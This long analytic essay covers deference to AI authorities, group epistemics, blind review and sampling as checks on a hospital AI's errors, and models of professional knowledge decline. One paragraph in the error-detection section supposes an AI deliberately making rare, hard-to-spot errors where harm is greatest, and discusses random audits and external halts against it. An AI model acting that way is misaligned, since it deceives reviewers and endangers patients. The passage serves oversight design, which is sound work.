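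Grundmann's version of preemption allows the doctor to use the swelling as evidence, because the AI has not considered it. She should start from the AI's 1% probability of a clot and raise it to about 6%. On the total evidence view, she can also give some weight to her own reading of the record. If that makes her starting point 2%, the swelling raises it to 11%. Either figure is a good reason to test for a clot. Critics who think preemption would make her ignore the swelling are therefore objecting to a cruder theory than Grundmann's.

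But the doctor can also type her observation into the system, and Lange recommends asking an AI for an updated assessment. Suppose the new estimate is 2%, because the record mentions an old knee injury that might explain the swelling. The estimate now takes into account everything she knows. Under preemption, her answer should also be 2%, whereas on the total evidence view she may still think the AI gives the old injury too much weight. The more information hospitals feed into their AIs, the more often the two views will lead to different answers. On both views, a doctor can still use what she can't put into words, such as an impression that the patient looks very ill.

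### Lange's case against preemption by AI

Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. The first is that people may defer uncritically. Authorities are fallible and may not know everything a layperson knows, but an AI's good record and opaque reasoning can lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. This is an objection to how people would apply preemption rather than to Grundmann's version of it, which exempts reasons the authority has probably missed. It is still serious, because a doctor who wrongly assumes the AI knows about the swollen leg will leave it out.

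Lange's second objection is that trust in a bad authority can become entrenched. People who grow up trusting one find it hard to reassess, and AI systems can also influence what their users read and believe. He adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people look for in a human expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. His third objection is that a person who sets her own reasons aside may get nothing in return, because many AI systems give a verdict without reasons. The points about missing self-doubt and missing reasons fit an image classifier better than a current language model, which can express doubt and will explain its answer if asked. But a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer, so it could make a user more trusting without making her better informed.

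Lange's alternative is to defer by default and hold back under four conditions. He presents it as a total evidence view, but in ordinary cases a user who follows it does what a preemptionist would do, and Grundmann also makes the exception for evidence that the AI did not consider. Much therefore depends on whether users can tell when a condition holds.

That exception is the easiest for one person to apply, at least when she knows what went into the system. She will find it harder to judge whether a question lies outside the area where the AI has been validated. Documentation may show that nobody tested it on children, but when a rare tumour looks like healthy tissue, nothing in the image shows that the case is unusual.

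Individuals mostly can't detect recurring errors. If an AI makes a certain mistake in one exam out of a thousand, a radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year will come across it about five times in that year. She will recognise a pattern only if she learns how those patients fared and sees what they have in common. The last condition, disagreement from a comparably reliable human or AI, is easy to recognise when it occurs. But colleagues who have already adopted the AI's answer won't disagree, and another AI with similar training may make the same mistake. An institution that keeps records and collects unaided judgements can check for both recurring errors and disagreement much better than any of its doctors can.

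Lange admits that few current systems would easily qualify for deference on his account. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to find out when they have reason not to defer. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a procedure for questioning odd results.

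### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that an AI can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. They argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to rely on a superior source would then be a duty to rely on the person and the AI together. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they do allow the AI alone a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

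Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts against Boisseau's recent attack. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also reject the assumption that something must be either a scientific instrument or an expert, and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case in which the two categories overlap. Jäger takes an intermediate position on instruments in general. People do speak of instruments as having authority, but he considers the authority of persons more fundamental because people make the instruments.

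The track-record argument depends little on who is right about whether the model understands. It requires only that the source be more reliable than the user. A thermometer is more reliable than a hand on the forehead, even though it understands nothing about fever. A doctor who decides that o1 lacks understanding still has to explain why she would go against its record.

Understanding matters more for knowing where reliability ends. A human expert who understands a subject can often recognise that a case is strange and say so, while a system that has merely been accurate so far may confidently answer a question it can't handle. The hybrid view is attractive here because it makes the person responsible for knowing when to rely on the AI. By the same reasoning, if a doctor copies every answer, the hybrid is no more of an expert than the AI alone.

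### What is rational for one person and for a group

Grundmann considers an objection about two moral philosophers, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot. If one of them were slightly more reliable and the other therefore always deferred, their debates would end and philosophy would be worse off. He replies that people who debate at that level usually have arguments they haven't yet shared, so preemption doesn't apply. He also accepts that what a person ought rationally to believe can differ from what would help inquiry.

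Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, prove a version of this claim mathematically. In one of their examples, a group of doctors tries out several treatments for a disease. In each round, every doctor picks a treatment, observes how well it works and sees the results of the colleagues she is in contact with. A method of choosing is successful if the probability of picking one of the best treatments approaches 100% as the rounds go on.

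Suppose that in round n a doctor tries a random treatment with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses the one that has worked best so far. If she works alone, she will eventually settle on the best treatment. Her random trials become rarer, with about seven in the first thousand rounds, but they never stop.

Now suppose she experiments less when she has more results from other people. In the paper's example, the probability of a random trial becomes 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of results she has seen divided by the number she has produced herself. If she works alone, k is 1 and the probability is still 1/n. In a group of three who share everything, k is 3, and she can expect to make only about 1.2 random trials in total, however long she continues. All three may then settle on an inferior treatment because the best one happened to do badly in early trials. The method works for each of them alone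 but fails when they all rely on one another's experiments.

Conversely, learners who would be unreliable alone can be reliable as a group. Suppose each doctor has a favourite treatment, which she tries with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. Alone, she could easily get stuck, since she never gives most of the other treatments a fair trial. But if every treatment is some doctor's favourite and the doctors share their results, their stubbornness ensures that the best treatment gets enough trials, and the whole group ends up using it.

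The theorems concern what happens after unlimited time, and the model contains no AI and no member who is more accurate than the rest. The doctors also learn from one another's results, not opinions. So the theorems don't show that deferring to an AI harms a group. They do show that a group can do badly when everyone uses a method that would serve any one member well. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that this conflict is avoidable, because a group always succeeds if each member's method would find a best option no matter what the others did.

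Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the theoretical point but are sceptical of claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They discuss information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own evidence, and argue that it is more fruitful to see these situations in terms of cooperation. On that view, a doctor who records her own opinion even though the AI is more likely to be right need not be irrational. She may be contributing something her colleagues need, even if doing so leaves her slightly worse off.

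Grundmann's theory relies on such contributions more than he acknowledges. He has to explain how a patient could reject an absurd instruction, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. His main answer is that she knows what other experts think, and would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. Even laypeople can supply evidence of this kind. If 1,000 of them independently agree on the result of a calculation, and each is right slightly more than half of the time, he says their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. Eleven laypeople would be enough if each were right 55% of the time.

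None of this works if the other people have deferred to the same authority. Grundmann concedes that in a community with no access to outside medical opinion, it might be rational to accept the 4,000 pills. A hospital in which everyone has adopted the AI's answers resembles that community, because a colleague asked for a second opinion would only repeat the AI's. Deferring is safest when people can check the authority against others who have not deferred to it, so each additional person who defers makes deferring a little less safe for everyone else.

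### Impressions and beliefs

People can avoid part of this conflict by keeping two opinions separate. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguish an independent impression, which is how a question looks to someone based on her own reasons, from what she believes after taking other people's views into account. Grundmann makes a similar distinction, using the example of a logic student who is told by his instructor that an argument is valid when it seems clearly invalid to him. The instructor has no time to explain. The student should believe the instructor, but the argument may still seem invalid to him. He can say both that it seems invalid and that he believes it is valid without contradicting himself.

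Reporting impressions can make a large difference to a group. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and four doctors are each right 70% of the time, with all their errors unrelated. In about 2% of cases, all four doctors have the impression that the AI is wrong. Each doctor, considering only her own impression and the AI's record, should still believe the AI. If the doctors share only those beliefs, the group has five votes for the AI's answer and no reason to suspect an error. If they share their impressions instead, they can work out that the AI has a 61% chance of being wrong. They can do this without anyone holding an irrational belief. Whenever the doctors' impressions differ, the patient still gets the AI's answer.

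The distinction therefore makes it logically consistent to defer and still contribute independent evidence, but doing both is difficult in practice. Doctors have to record their impressions before they see the AI's answer, because it may influence how they reconstruct them later. Forming an impression also takes nearly as much work as deciding the case. Someone who expects to discard her impression will be tempted to form it carelessly, unless her employer gives her time for it and somebody reads what she writes. The institution also needs a rule for acting on impressions, such as investigating whenever several people independently disagree with the AI, and this requires separating the decision from the check.

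Keeping two opinions separate doesn't help if a doctor's unaided judgement has changed lastingly. A doctor who has come to judge as the AI does will honestly report an impression that contains the AI's systematic errors.

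## How much human disagreement is worth as a detector of AI errors

When a doctor's unaided judgement contradicts an AI that is usually right, the doctor is probably wrong. If a hospital investigates these disagreements to find the AI's mistakes, the AI will therefore have made no mistake in most of the cases it investigates. A worked example with invented numbers helps show when the investigations are still worthwhile.

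### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day that each need a yes or a no. The AI gets 2% of them wrong, unaided reviewers get 15% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. An average day then looks like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 833 | 147 |
| AI wrong | 17 | 3 |

The reviewers disagree with the AI in 164 cases, and the AI is wrong in 17 of these, or about 10%. Disagreement flags 17 of the AI's 20 errors (85%). It misses the other three because the reviewers are also wrong in those cases and, with only two possible answers, give the same answer as the AI.

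So a disagreement raises the chance of an AI error from 2% to 10%, and an agreement lowers it to 0.4%. A supervisor can easily waste this information by dismissing every disagreement as the reviewer's mistake. The supervisor will be right nine times out of ten but will learn nothing about the AI from them.

A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one flag is known, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%.

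The hospital can use the same method by giving its 164 disputed cases to a second reviewer who has not seen either answer. If she also contradicts the AI, the chance that the AI is wrong rises to about 40%, and if a third reviewer does too, it rises to 79%. The second review cuts the 164 cases to about 37, and the third cuts them to about 16. Some real AI errors are lost as well, leaving 14 of the original 17 after the second review and 12 after the third. This only works if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If they all get the same difficult cases wrong, many of the false alarms will remain.

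### The price of convergence

Now suppose the reviewers converge by adopting the AI's answer in a random 90% of cases and judging the other 10% for themselves, and the reviewer's answer is still final. Their error rate falls from 15% to 3.3% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15%). But they can flag an AI error only if they judge the case for themselves and get it right, so they now flag 8.5% of the AI's errors instead of 85%.

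For ordinary errors this is plainly a good trade. The worry is systematic errors, so suppose the AI also consistently gets one kind of case wrong, and that kind turns up once in 10,000 cases, or every ten days. The error is harder to see than most, and a reviewer who judges for herself spots it only half the time. Once reviewers have flagged it five times, the hospital recognises the pattern and warns everyone, and the error does no more harm.

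Without convergence, it takes ten occurrences on average to produce five flags, so the hospital needs about 100 days. The reviewers stop five of the errors and five get through. With convergence, they spot only one occurrence in 20, so five flags take an average of 100 occurrences, or 1,000 days, and 95 errors get through. It could easily take longer by chance, since there is a 44% chance that the converged reviewers will have produced fewer than five flags after 1,000 days.

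Over those 1,000 days, convergence prevents about 117,000 ordinary errors (11.7% of a million cases) and lets through 90 extra systematic ones. It therefore does more harm than good only if each of the 90 is worse than about 1,300 ordinary errors.

Few mistakes are that much worse than the average one. Suppose every systematic error causes lasting harm but only one ordinary error in 100 does. Convergence then prevents 1,170 cases of lasting harm and adds 90. If only one ordinary error in 2,000 does, convergence prevents about 59 cases and still adds 90.

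With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even point is 100 ordinary errors for each percentage point of the AI's lead. The lead here is 13 points, so the break-even point is 1,300 errors. A lead of less than four points, like o1's over the better physician at admission, would put it below 400.

Over 1,000 days, convergence does the most harm if unaided reviewers spot the systematic error half of the time, which is the guess used here. It then lets through 90 extra errors, compared with 45 if unaided reviewers always spotted the error. If they spotted it only 5% of the time, they would need 1,000 days to recognise it even without convergence. Convergence would then add only four or five errors, because reviewers would have had little ability to lose.

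Assuming that people copy at random also makes convergence look worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which the monitor has to notice relevant cues and distinguish them from everything else. A reviewer who is good at this will copy less when something looks odd. If reviewers were three times as likely to judge for themselves when they met the systematic error, they would recognise it in about 333 days, and 28 errors would get through instead of 95.

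### When the break-even point moves

Some errors become more harmful the longer they continue, for instance because later decisions build on them. Suppose the second occurrence of the systematic error does twice as much harm as the first, the third does three times as much, and so on. Without convergence, the occurrences that get through then do about 28 times as much harm together as the first one alone. With convergence, they do about 4,800 times as much. Convergence now does more harm than good if the first occurrence is worse than about 25 ordinary errors, rather than 1,300.

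Stopping the first error matters most when the harm is irreversible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how far AI should be allowed to write, defend and attack software without supervision. An error that someone can undo does limited harm, but if a single error could do catastrophic and permanent damage, it hardly helps for the hospital to recognise the pattern sooner. A reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping the first occurrence without convergence and a 5% chance with it. Even 50% is too low, so a decision of this kind needs a much better safeguard than one unconverged reviewer.

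The hospital also needs enough staff to investigate the disagreements. Without convergence, only one in 3,280 comes from the systematic error, so the hospital must find five relevant cases among 16,400. If its staff can investigate only 20 disagreements a day, chosen at random, they will check about an eighth of them and take 820 days to recognise the error. Converged reviewers produce only 16 disagreements a day, so the staff can investigate them all, but recognising the error takes 1,000 days. Without convergence, the hospital therefore learns of the error only about six months sooner, and it gets 15% of its answers wrong instead of 3.3%.

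Sharing the flags has the opposite effect. If 100 such hospitals use the same AI and pool their flags, even converged reviewers will recognise the error in ten days, after 95 errors have got through across all the hospitals. The gain in ordinary accuracy is 100 times larger, so the break-even point rises to 130,000 ordinary errors. If each hospital keeps its flags to itself, the break-even point stays at 1,300. A shared AI spreads a systematic error to every hospital, but this also produces enough cases to reveal the error quickly if someone collects them.

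Everything so far assumes that the AI's mistakes are accidents. An AI might also make rare errors deliberately, because training gave it the wrong aims or because someone tampered with it. It could answer correctly in almost every case and go wrong only where the damage was greatest or detection least likely. Its average record, and any break-even figure based on past errors, would then be of little use. It could also choose wrong answers that look right to reviewers, so a 50% chance of spotting them would be optimistic. Random checks still help, as long as the AI can't predict which cases people will check. Ghanem adds that someone needs the power to halt the system from outside, since an attacker who has compromised the AI has also compromised every check that relies on it.

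### Independent work, shared mistakes

The example began with reviewers whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. Two parties who work separately can still make related errors. Software engineers once assumed otherwise in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions side by side and uses the answer that most of them give. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions and treating matching outputs as correct.

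Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

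Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such tests from the programs' individual failure rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis all the shared faults appeared at both universities. Several were mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer, working independently, forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

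The experiment used versions of one fairly small program, written mostly by programmers with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one hypothesis about the method, that the versions fail independently.

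In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as a clear benefit. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting removed scattered errors, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared a fault.

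How much do shared mistakes matter to the hospital? Ghanem uses a formula that goes back to a 1985 model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee. Applied to the AI and a reviewer, it is

share of cases where both are wrong = (AI's error rate × reviewer's error rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the AI and the reviewers tend to err on the same cases. If it is zero, both are wrong in 0.3% of cases, which gives the three a day in the table. If reviewers still err in 15% of all cases but in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, ten AI errors a day go unflagged instead of three, and only 7% of disagreements involve an AI error.

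This takes an error correlation of only 0.14. The AI is wrong so rarely that the correlation can't rise above 0.34 in this example, and at 0.34 the reviewers miss all of its errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on detecting synthetic legal evidence, measured correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual AI models in whether they judged the same images correctly. People and AI had different error rates in that study, so its figures don't apply directly to the hospital example. But in that example, a correlation of 0.26, which looks low, would mean that unaided reviewers catch only a fifth of the AI's errors.

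Ghanem recommends measuring independence for each pair of AI and checker instead of inferring it because they work separately. The test compares how often the checker misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses planted errors from other sources. If she misses 50% of the first and 15% of the second, the ratio is 3.3, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1. The test needs cases with known answers and has to be repeated for each new version of the AI.

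### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

Converged reviewers, who copy the AI 90% of the time, agree with it in 98.4% of cases, and a manager could easily take this as evidence that the AI is working well. But their agreement only cuts the chance of an AI error from 2% to 1.9%, compared with 0.4% if they judged every case independently. A manager who doesn't know about the copying will think the agreed answers are about a fifth as likely to be wrong as they really are.

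Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. People make it when they treat overlapping sources as separate confirmation, for example by reading the same news agency report in two newspapers and believing it more firmly because it appeared twice.

Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake with an AI's advice. She and the AI each have some evidence about an unknown number, and part of it is the same. She combines the two answers as if none of it were. If T is the total amount of evidence she thinks she has and S is the amount she counts twice, her expected squared error is

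1/T + 2S/T²

The first term is the error she believes she has, and the second is the error the overlap adds. Suppose background knowledge is worth one unit of evidence, her own observations are worth one, and the AI's are worth three, but nine tenths of the evidence in her observations is also in the AI's. She thinks she has five units of evidence and an expected squared error of 0.2, but the expected squared error is actually 0.272.

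| Who decides | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.5 |
| The person with the AI, counting the overlap twice | 0.272 |
| The AI alone | 0.25 |
| The person with the AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.249 |

The AI helps her a lot, but she would do better to accept its answer unchanged. Even if she combined both answers perfectly, she would hardly improve on the AI's, because hers contains so little information that the AI's lacks.

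In the model, advice from an AI can make a person less accurate than she would be alone. This happens only if the AI is fairly weak and she already has more than half of its evidence. If the AI has at least twice as much evidence as she does, her evidence can make up at most half of the AI's, so the advice can't make her less accurate. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually be more accurate than a person with AI advice. That result is about average accuracy, and the model doesn't measure whether the person would notice a particular kind of error.

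A high rate of agreement can't show this either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that grade medical notes written by other AI systems, and gives an example that applies equally to human checkers. A checker and a panel of clinicians disagree on ten notes out of 100, because the checker has passed five unsafe notes and rejected five safe ones. The checker has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five, and agreement is 90% in both cases. The rarer the failures are, the less we can learn from the rate of agreement about whether a checker can detect them.

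### Checks other than human judgement

Besides human disagreement, later outcomes can sometimes reveal an AI's errors. Surgeons in the United States use a calculator that predicts deaths and complications, and Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that its developers could compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes of more than 1.4 million patients.

If the hospital in the example learned the true answer to every case after 60 days, it could recognise the systematic error after five occurrences, or in about 110 days. That is almost as fast as with reviewers whose judgement had not converged on the AI's, and the hospital could do it even if its reviewers always copied the AI. But hospitals often learn the truth in only some cases. A biopsy gives a definite result for patients the AI refers, whereas a patient it wrongly clears may never return. Unaided human judgement is therefore most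 useful in cases where the hospital would not otherwise discover the error.

Software that follows fixed rules can check some of an AI's work, such as the arithmetic of a drug dose, without sharing the AI's tendencies. Where such checks exist, Ghanem prefers them to review by another AI. But they cover only what someone thought to specify. A second AI can judge much more, though it may share the first one's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for instance, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 forecasts.

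Ghanem therefore doesn't assume that an independent check must be human. He reserves three functions for people: deciding what a system ought to do, answering for the results and stopping the system as a last resort. None of these requires a person to approve each answer. The argument is persuasive for software, which has many fixed checks, but weaker for reading X-rays, because no rule defines what a tumour looks like.

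### Separating the decision from the check

In both of the hospital's options so far, the reviewer's answer is final, which is strange when a reviewer is wrong in nine out of ten disagreements. The converged reviewers override the AI about 16 times a day and are right in fewer than two of those cases, so their overrides raise the error rate from the AI's 2% to 3.3%.

A third option is to act on the AI's answer in every case and have reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. The hospital uses their judgements only to look for patterns in the AI's errors. The table compares the options over 1,000 days, leaving aside any individual errors that an investigation corrects in time.

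| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Days to recognise the systematic error | Systematic errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide unaided | 150,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Reviewers decide but copy the AI 90% of the time | 33,000 | 1,000 | 95 |
| AI decides, reviewers judge 10% blind | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI decides, reviewers judge 25% blind | 20,000 | 400 | 40 |
| AI decides, reviewers judge everything blind | 20,000 | 100 | 10 |

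A blind sample of about 11% of cases is enough to produce fewer errors of both kinds than convergence does. It requires hardly any more unaided judgement, since converged reviewers already judge 10% of cases for themselves. If reviewers judge every case blind, they recognise the systematic error as quickly as unaided reviewers do. This lets through five more systematic errors than unaided review, because the AI's answer stands until the hospital sees the pattern, but it avoids 130,000 ordinary errors. Unaided review would be the better choice only if each systematic error were worse than 26,000 ordinary ones.

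The main burden is reviewers' time. If an unaided judgement takes ten minutes and investigating a disagreement takes half an hour, a 10% sample needs about 25 hours of work a day, or three full-time people. Reviewing every case needs about 250 hours a day. The hospital could start with full blind review when it installs or updates the AI, and reduce the sample later. After 200 days of full review, there is a 97% chance that the systematic error will have produced at least five flags. If the hospital then drops to 10%, reviewers will have judged 28% of the cases over the first 1,000 days.

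*Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a similar arrangement in a study of research papers. An automated system labelled all 19,405 papers, and a human reviewer who could not see its labels judged 1,000 of them. Based on that audit, the study reduced one of its main counts to about 42% of the system's figure. A blind sample of about 5% was enough to reveal a large overall bias. It would probably have missed a rare error, because a random sample of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including any mistake that affects one case in 10,000.

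Small samples can give false reassurance. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second AI model checked 40 items and agreed on every one. The study correctly notes that the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7%, and that agreement between two models is not verification. A sample needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including the hospital's systematic error at least once. Reviewers recognise the error only half of the time, so they need to check about 60,000 cases to have a 95% chance of flagging it at least once, which takes 600 days at 100 cases a day.

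A hospital can speed this up by choosing cases in which errors are more likely. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to use a confidence score to audit as few decisions as possible while limiting the share of AI errors that nobody audits. This makes sense when the AI is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. But if a rare tumour looks exactly like healthy tissue, the AI may be wrong and very confident. Some of the sample should therefore be random and include cases in which nobody has seen a problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing random cases of agreement as well as high-risk cases, because both sides may have made the same mistake. They also recommend keeping the two sets of results separate.

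Ghanem predicts that when there are many cases, checking a sample would work better than asking someone to approve every answer, since people stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right. He offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. Blind reviewers could also get careless if their answers never affect a patient. One precaution is to mix in cases with known answers and measure how many errors each reviewer catches.

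The people in the sample must also still be able to do the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a related safeguard for companies whose AI now writes most of their code. Independent auditors would select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI developers that requires this.

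A hospital could test its reviewers in a similar way, but it would need cases whose true answers don't come from the AI. Without such a test, reviewers who had gradually started to judge cases as the AI does would find fewer and fewer problems, and the hospital might conclude that the AI was improving.

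## Models of communities that rely on one AI over time

The reviewers in the hospital example kept the same skills for years, and the AI never learned from them. In practice, doctors who can get a good answer from an AI may study less, developers may retrain the AI on what doctors write, and researchers who all take the same advice may stop trying alternatives. Three models from 2026, two mathematical and one a computer simulation, each follow one of these effects over time. Their results depend on their assumptions and are not measurements of a real profession.

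### When advice replaces learning

In the working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms, and is useless to a doctor without the general knowledge to interpret it.

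A doctor who makes the effort to study a case learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. Her addition is too small to affect her own results, so she studies only to learn about the patient. When an AI offers advice about the patient, the more accurate the advice is, the less she gains by studying the case herself, so she studies less. This is rational for her, but it leaves her colleagues with less to build on.

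General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, K, which is the inverse of the variance of the profession's best estimate. If everyone's effort adds C in each period, and changes in the world add a variance of D, then

next period's K = 1 / (1/(K + C) + D)

If D is 0.1 and nobody contributes for one period, K falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The profession needs to add about 1.9 every period to keep K at 3.5.

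The table shows the model's long-run outcomes for the profession, calculated from invented values. A decision succeeds only if the doctor gets both the general and the specific parts right. The first column gives the AI's information about the case as a multiple of what the doctor knows before making any effort.

| AI's information | Effort compared with no AI | Specific part right | General part right | Both right | Both right if the AI also adds general knowledge |
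|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72% | 94% | 68% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 89% | 86% | 76% | 83% |
| 3 | 11% | 96% | 75% | 72% | 87% |
| 6 | 1% | 99% | 51% | 50% | 90% |

Leaving the last column aside, a moderately accurate AI improves decisions, but a very accurate one makes them worse than no AI at all. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare generally rises to a peak and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. The AI in their model makes only scattered errors, so this loss would add to any harm from systematic errors that people fail to notice.

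The decline can turn into a collapse if effort depends strongly enough on its reward. The elasticity of effort measures this dependence. At an elasticity of 1, as in the table, halving the reward for extra effort halves the effort. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge (K) is already low, halving it again cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also reduces the reward for effort by about 29%, because specific knowledge is less useful to people who know less in general. At an elasticity of 4, this lower reward cuts people's actual effort to a quarter as well (0.71⁴), matching the fall in the effort needed. At an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so K falls further, and the process repeats until no general knowledge is left.

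When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it as long as the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, every community loses all of its general knowledge, and the change at the threshold is sudden. The critical elasticity of 4 is specific to the model's equations. It would be 8, for example, if contributions to general knowledge grew only with the square root of effort.

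Nobody knows which side of the line real professions are on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) criticises the model for depending on an elasticity that its authors did not measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect this elasticity to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability give them other reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise say that medical training standards make effort less elastic. But a low elasticity rules out only the trap at zero, and general knowledge still declines as the AI improves, as the table shows.

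The closest Kallel and El Louadi come to evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions to places researchers can't see.

Kallel and El Louadi also say the model predicts that the AI's advice will eventually get worse as the human knowledge behind it declines, but the equations don't include this effect. They keep the AI's accuracy fixed, so its advice about each patient stays equally good while doctors lose the knowledge they need to use it. The model's result therefore doesn't depend on the AI learning from people, and would also hold for an AI that learned about patients directly from scans and blood tests.

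This would change if the AI produced general knowledge too. Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI already does so, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include this possibility. They prove that K then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice about cases still reduces it, and they conclude that their main results survive. That is correct for general knowledge, but the effect of the AI's accuracy on decisions can reverse. The last column of the table shows the results if the AI adds one unit of general knowledge per period, about half of what doctors contributed without AI. The most accurate AI then leads to the best decisions instead of the worst.

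People could also supply the missing knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and that each generation replaces the last all at once. Real professions have older members who teach and maintain standards, much as grandmothers in human societies help to raise children and pass on what they know. These members don't do this work to learn about individual cases, so an AI that advises on cases wouldn't discourage them.

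In the equations, their contribution works like the AI's general knowledge, so Robbins is right that it removes the trap at zero. If senior doctors added only a twentieth of what the whole profession contributed without AI, the success rate with the most accurate AI in the table would rise from 50% to 70%. But today's senior doctors became experts by working through cases themselves. If junior doctors no longer do that, it is unclear who will replace the senior ones.

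Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make the AI's advice less precise. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice entirely until that knowledge recovered. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse, although individual professions might be able to impose limits. They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling of what people learn. This increases welfare however accurate the AI is, but it has diminishing returns. In a large community, each tenfold increase in the pool of contributors raises the AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses by only about the same amount.

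### When an AI learns from the people it advises

A second paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models an AI whose only information is what people believe. Each person receives one piece of noisy evidence about an unknown number at the start, and none afterwards. People then influence one another as in the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to.

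Adding the AI gives two updating rules. The AI's next answer is a mixture of its current answer, a, and a weighted average of people's current beliefs, m:

next a = ρa + (1 − ρ)m

The weights in m represent how much each person contributes to the training data, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is how slowly the AI changes. A person's next belief is a mixture of what she hears from other people, s, and the AI's current answer:

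next p = (1 − β)s + βa

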